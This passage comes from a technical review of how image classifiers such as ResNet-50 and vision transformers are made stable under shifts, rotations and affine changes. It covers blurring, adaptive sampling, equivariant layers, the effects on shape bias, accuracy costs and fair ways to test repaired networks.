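Blurring alone helped almost as much as training on shifted pictures, and combining the two worked best. On ImageNet, the same blur raised ResNet-50's consistency by 2.1 percentage points and its accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the filter. Azulay and Weiss found that networks with blurring were stable on pictures similar to the training pictures, but a one-pixel shift still had up to a 20% chance of changing the label they gave to unusual pictures.

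Later designs refine this idea. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) has the network calculate a different blur for each part of the picture, so it can treat fine detail and noise differently. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) instead changes which values the network keeps. In one dimension, the network compares the values at even positions with those at odd positions and keeps the stronger set. In the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, it keeps the set containing the 1, even if the row shifts by one position. With this adaptive sampling, the network gives exactly the same answer after any whole-pixel shift, if the picture wraps around at its edges.

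*Alias-Free ViT* applies the blurring approach to transformers. Its redesigned transformer compares whole channels instead of patches. A channel is the list of values that one feature takes across the picture. The model compares two channels by multiplying them position by position and adding up the products, so the sum stays the same if both channels shift together. It also drops the position vectors and filters out fine detail before each reduction in size.

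The table compares three versions of the same transformer on ImageNet. Consistency is the share of pictures to which the model gave the same label before and after a random wrap-around shift.

| Version | Accuracy | Whole-pixel consistency | Half-pixel consistency | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
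| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

The alias-free version is not perfectly stable, because one of its operations still creates some false detail. Replacing this operation with a polynomial would make the network exactly stable in theory, but doing so lowered accuracy a lot. The alias-free version also made mistakes on crops that imitate the movement of a real camera, which doesn't produce wrap-around shifts.

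### Averaging over positions

*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* proposes a way to make already trained networks more stable with less training. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, ends with layers that have a separate weight for every position. The method replaces these layers with global average pooling, which reduces each filter's grid of outputs to its mean. A wheel filter's mean response is roughly the same wherever the wheel appears in the picture. Only a small final layer then needs training.

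The team tested several versions on 160 ImageNet categories, with shifts of up to 50 pixels in each direction. The average accuracy loss relative to centred pictures fell from 0.09 to 0.05 in the version with pooling at several depths, and to 0.06 in the simplest version. The paper's summary combines the best results of these two versions, taking the 66.4% accuracy and the 98% cut in trainable parameters from the simplest one and the 0.05 loss from the other.

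Accuracy still rose and fell with the size of the shift because the earlier pooling layers still subsample. ResNet-50 already ends with global average pooling, yet one-pixel shifts still change its predictions, so this fix is mainly useful for older designs.

### Building in rotation and shear

A group-equivariant layer extends the way convolution handles shifts to other transformations. A common version applies every filter in four orientations and their mirror images, for eight copies in all. If the image is rotated by a quarter turn, the same responses appear in new positions and in a different order among the copies, so averaging over copies and positions gives the same result as before.

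This is exact for quarter turns and reflections, as long as subsampling doesn't disturb the grid, but no copy matches a filter turned by 10 degrees. Yang and colleagues tested such a network on CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 30 degrees. Its worst-case accuracy was 16.9%, but training on randomly rotated pictures raised this to 71.6%. The ordinary network trained with random copies and the penalty did slightly better, at 73.2%. They didn't combine the penalty with the equivariant network.

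The full affine group is much harder to cover. A rotation has one parameter, so ten angles need ten copies of each filter. The affine matrix has four parameters, so ten values for each would need 10,000 copies. *Adaptive aggregation of Monte Carlo augmented decomposed filters* (2023) notes that affine networks of this kind rarely include shear.

*Lie Group Decompositions for Equivariant Neural Networks* (2023) does include it, by sampling transformations instead of covering them all. The network is equivariant only in expectation, so errors would cancel over many random samples, but a single run is approximate. The networks were trained on 50,000 ordinary MNIST digits and tested on 320,000 affine-transformed ones. The version that covers only area-preserving transformations, such as rotation and shear, beat all earlier equivariant networks. The version that also covers scaling did slightly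 worse, perhaps because the test digits varied little in size. *Affine Invariance in Continuous-Domain Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) proves a bound on how much the output of one three-layer design can change under an affine transformation.

Another approach is to leave the classifier alone and straighten the picture first. *Lie Algebra Canonicalization* (2024) searches for the transformation that makes a digit look most like an ordinary training digit, then passes the result to an existing network. This worked better than an earlier affine network on digits altered by affine and perspective transformations. But if the search can turn a picture upside down, it could easily change a 9 into a 6. Results on digits are also weak evidence of how well the method would work on photographs with cluttered backgrounds.

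| Remedy | Exact for | Approximate for |
|---|---|---|
| Training on altered copies | nothing | the transformations and ranges used in training |
| Blur before subsampling | no additional shifts | small shifts |
| Adaptive sampling | whole-pixel wrap-around shifts | fractional and camera-like shifts |
| Alias-free transformer | nothing, as built | whole-pixel, fractional and camera-like shifts |
| Global average pooling | shifts by multiples of the subsampling factor, apart from edge effects | other shifts |
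| Filters in eight orientations | quarter turns and reflections, if subsampling respects them | nothing by design |
| Sampled affine layers | nothing in a single run | rotation, shear, scaling and shifts, depending on the version |

### What the remedies do to shape bias

The most direct evidence comes from Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one change at a time and tested each version on the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues. In the last row, centre crops replace random crops.

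| Change to training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Turns by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 19.4% | 10.8% | 45.1% | 75.7% |
| Blur | 25.2% | 14.1% | 41.7% | 75.8% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Noise | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Centre crops | 28.4% | 16.3% | 41.1% | 70.7% |

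Training on rotated pictures had almost no effect on shape bias. Blur, colour distortion and noise all raised it, although none of them moves the outline. This makes sense if a network relies less on a cue that becomes unreliable. Noise damages fine texture but leaves the large shapes, whereas rotation turns both together, so neither becomes more reliable than the other.

Random cropping, which includes an affine transformation, lowers shape bias. It selects a region covering 8% to 100% of the picture, with sides in a ratio between 3:4 and 4:3, and resizes it to a square. This amounts to a shift and an unequal scaling, which enlarges the smallest regions about 3.5 times. Hermann and colleagues suspected that the cropping itself lowers shape bias, because a small region of a dog photo often shows plenty of fur but little of the dog's outline. Consistent with this, shape bias rose from 36.1%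 to 48.7% when they raised the minimum region size to 64% of the picture in a network already trained with colour distortion, blur and noise. Varying the size and position of whole objects on a larger canvas would test the effect of the affine part alone.

The researchers also trained networks to predict whether a picture had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They then froze the convolutional layers and trained a new final stage on the ImageNet labels. This is nearly the opposite of rotation augmentation, because the network has to detect the rotation instead of ignoring it. Shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for the matching ordinary network, mostly because texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8%. Shape answers rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%. The network had mostly become worse at recognising texture, and its ImageNet accuracy was only 44.4%.

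Average pooling may also remove some information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal values of an ordinary ResNet-50 to identify the shape in each cue-conflict image. The classifiers were right 66.2% of the time with values from just before the final pooling, and less often with values from after it. Part of the drop may occur simply because pooling reduces each 7-by-7 grid to one number, so the classifier has far fewer values to use.

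Different augmentations seem to have distinct effects inside a network. In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) recorded networks' internal values for 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. They treated these values as clouds of points and compared the clouds after removing differences in position, size and orientation, much as Kendall's definition does for outlines. Stronger augmentation changed the cloud's shape along a fairly smooth path, and different augmentations changed it in different directions. "Shape" here means the arrangement of the points, so the study doesn't measure shape bias, but its results fit the finding that noise and rotation affect networks differently.

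### Does more shape bias bring stability?

Hermann and colleagues could have tested the reverse effect, because they produced a series of networks with shape biases from 19.5% to 62.2%. But their main tests used sketches and repainted pictures instead of rotated or rescaled ones. Accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. Running the same networks on rotated and rescaled photographs would be a simple and useful experiment.

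The closest evidence comes from tests by Geirhos and colleagues, in which more adversarial training raised ResNet-50's shape bias but did not protect it against rotation. In *Can We Have It All?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) found a more general trade-off. Training networks on larger rotations and shifts lowered their resistance to adversarial noise, and training them on stronger adversarial noise lowered their resistance to rotations and shifts. They also proved that this kind of trade-off occurs in a simple statistical model. Training on mild changes of both kinds and gradually making them stronger improved the balance. Since adversarial training is only one way to raise shape bias, the method used may matter more for stability than how high the shape bias gets.

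### What stability costs

Training on altered pictures can lower accuracy on upright ones, but how much varies a lot. Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet network lost ten points when trained with random rotations and shifts. Hermann and colleagues saw a loss of only 0.9 points with quarter and half turns, perhaps because they left half of the training pictures unrotated.

Yang and colleagues prove that if every altered version of a picture has the same correct label, then with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier that is best in the worst case is also best on ordinary pictures. This fits their house-number results, where accuracy on unaltered pictures rose slightly. Real house numbers already appear at various angles, so learning to handle rotation also helps with the ordinary test. On CIFAR-10, where objects are mostly upright, accuracy fell by 1.7 points with worst-of-ten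 training and the penalty.

The proof doesn't apply when the transformation changes the label. Suppose that an upside-down 6 looks exactly like a 9 and that all ten digits are equally common. A network that ignores half turns must give both digits the same label, so it gets half of the 6s and 9s wrong and can't exceed 90% accuracy, however much training data it has. Limiting the invariance to a smaller range of rotations avoids the problem. Training can do this easily, but layers that are invariant to every quarter turn can't, unless a later layer restores information about orientation.

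Raising shape bias can also lower accuracy, though a moderate increase doesn't have to. The network with a shape bias of 62.2% had an ImageNet accuracy of 71.1%, a loss of 5.5 points. Another network, trained with random crops, colour distortion and blur, reached a shape bias of 40.4% and an accuracy of 76.3%, slightly above the 75.8% of its ordinary counterpart.

### Testing a repaired network

Retesting a network on the pictures used to repair it is the test most likely to overstate the improvement, because the network may have memorised them. Some failures also disappear by chance when a network is retrained. Suppose a network fails on 100 of 1,000 pictures. A second network, trained the same way from different random starting values, might also fail on 100, only 60 of which the first network failed on. A tester who checked only the original 100 failures would report that 40% were repaired,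 even though the second network fails just as often.

Testing on new pictures solves this problem, but if those pictures are made the same way as the training pictures, good results don't show how the network handles other kinds of change. *FuzzInsight* (2026) evaluates retrained networks on ordinary pictures and on generated ones held back from training, but the generated ones all come from fuzzing. Gao and colleagues likewise trained and tested Sensei on the same operations within the same ranges. The rise from 4.8% to 79.9% is a real improvement for those rotations, shifts and shears, but it doesn't measure geometric stability in general.

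There is good evidence that such gains don't automatically carry over to other transformations or images. Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on shifts of up to 4 pixels, but its worst-case accuracy was 9.5% when the test included rotation. Engstrom and colleagues' rotation-trained network did much worse when mirrored parts of the image replaced the black corners. In *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023), Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues found that the pattern of invariance inside a network depended on the transformation and the dataset, but hardly on the network's random starting values. In a 2024 study by Yuan, Wang and Su, fine-tuning on failures made networks more fragile to about 30% of the transformations.

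A fairer test would leave some transformations out of training. For example, a team could train a network on rotations and shifts with black corners, then test it on new photographs with shear, perspective changes and a different way of filling the corners. The team should also train a control network for the same amount of time on untransformed pictures, since some of the improvement may come from the extra training alone.
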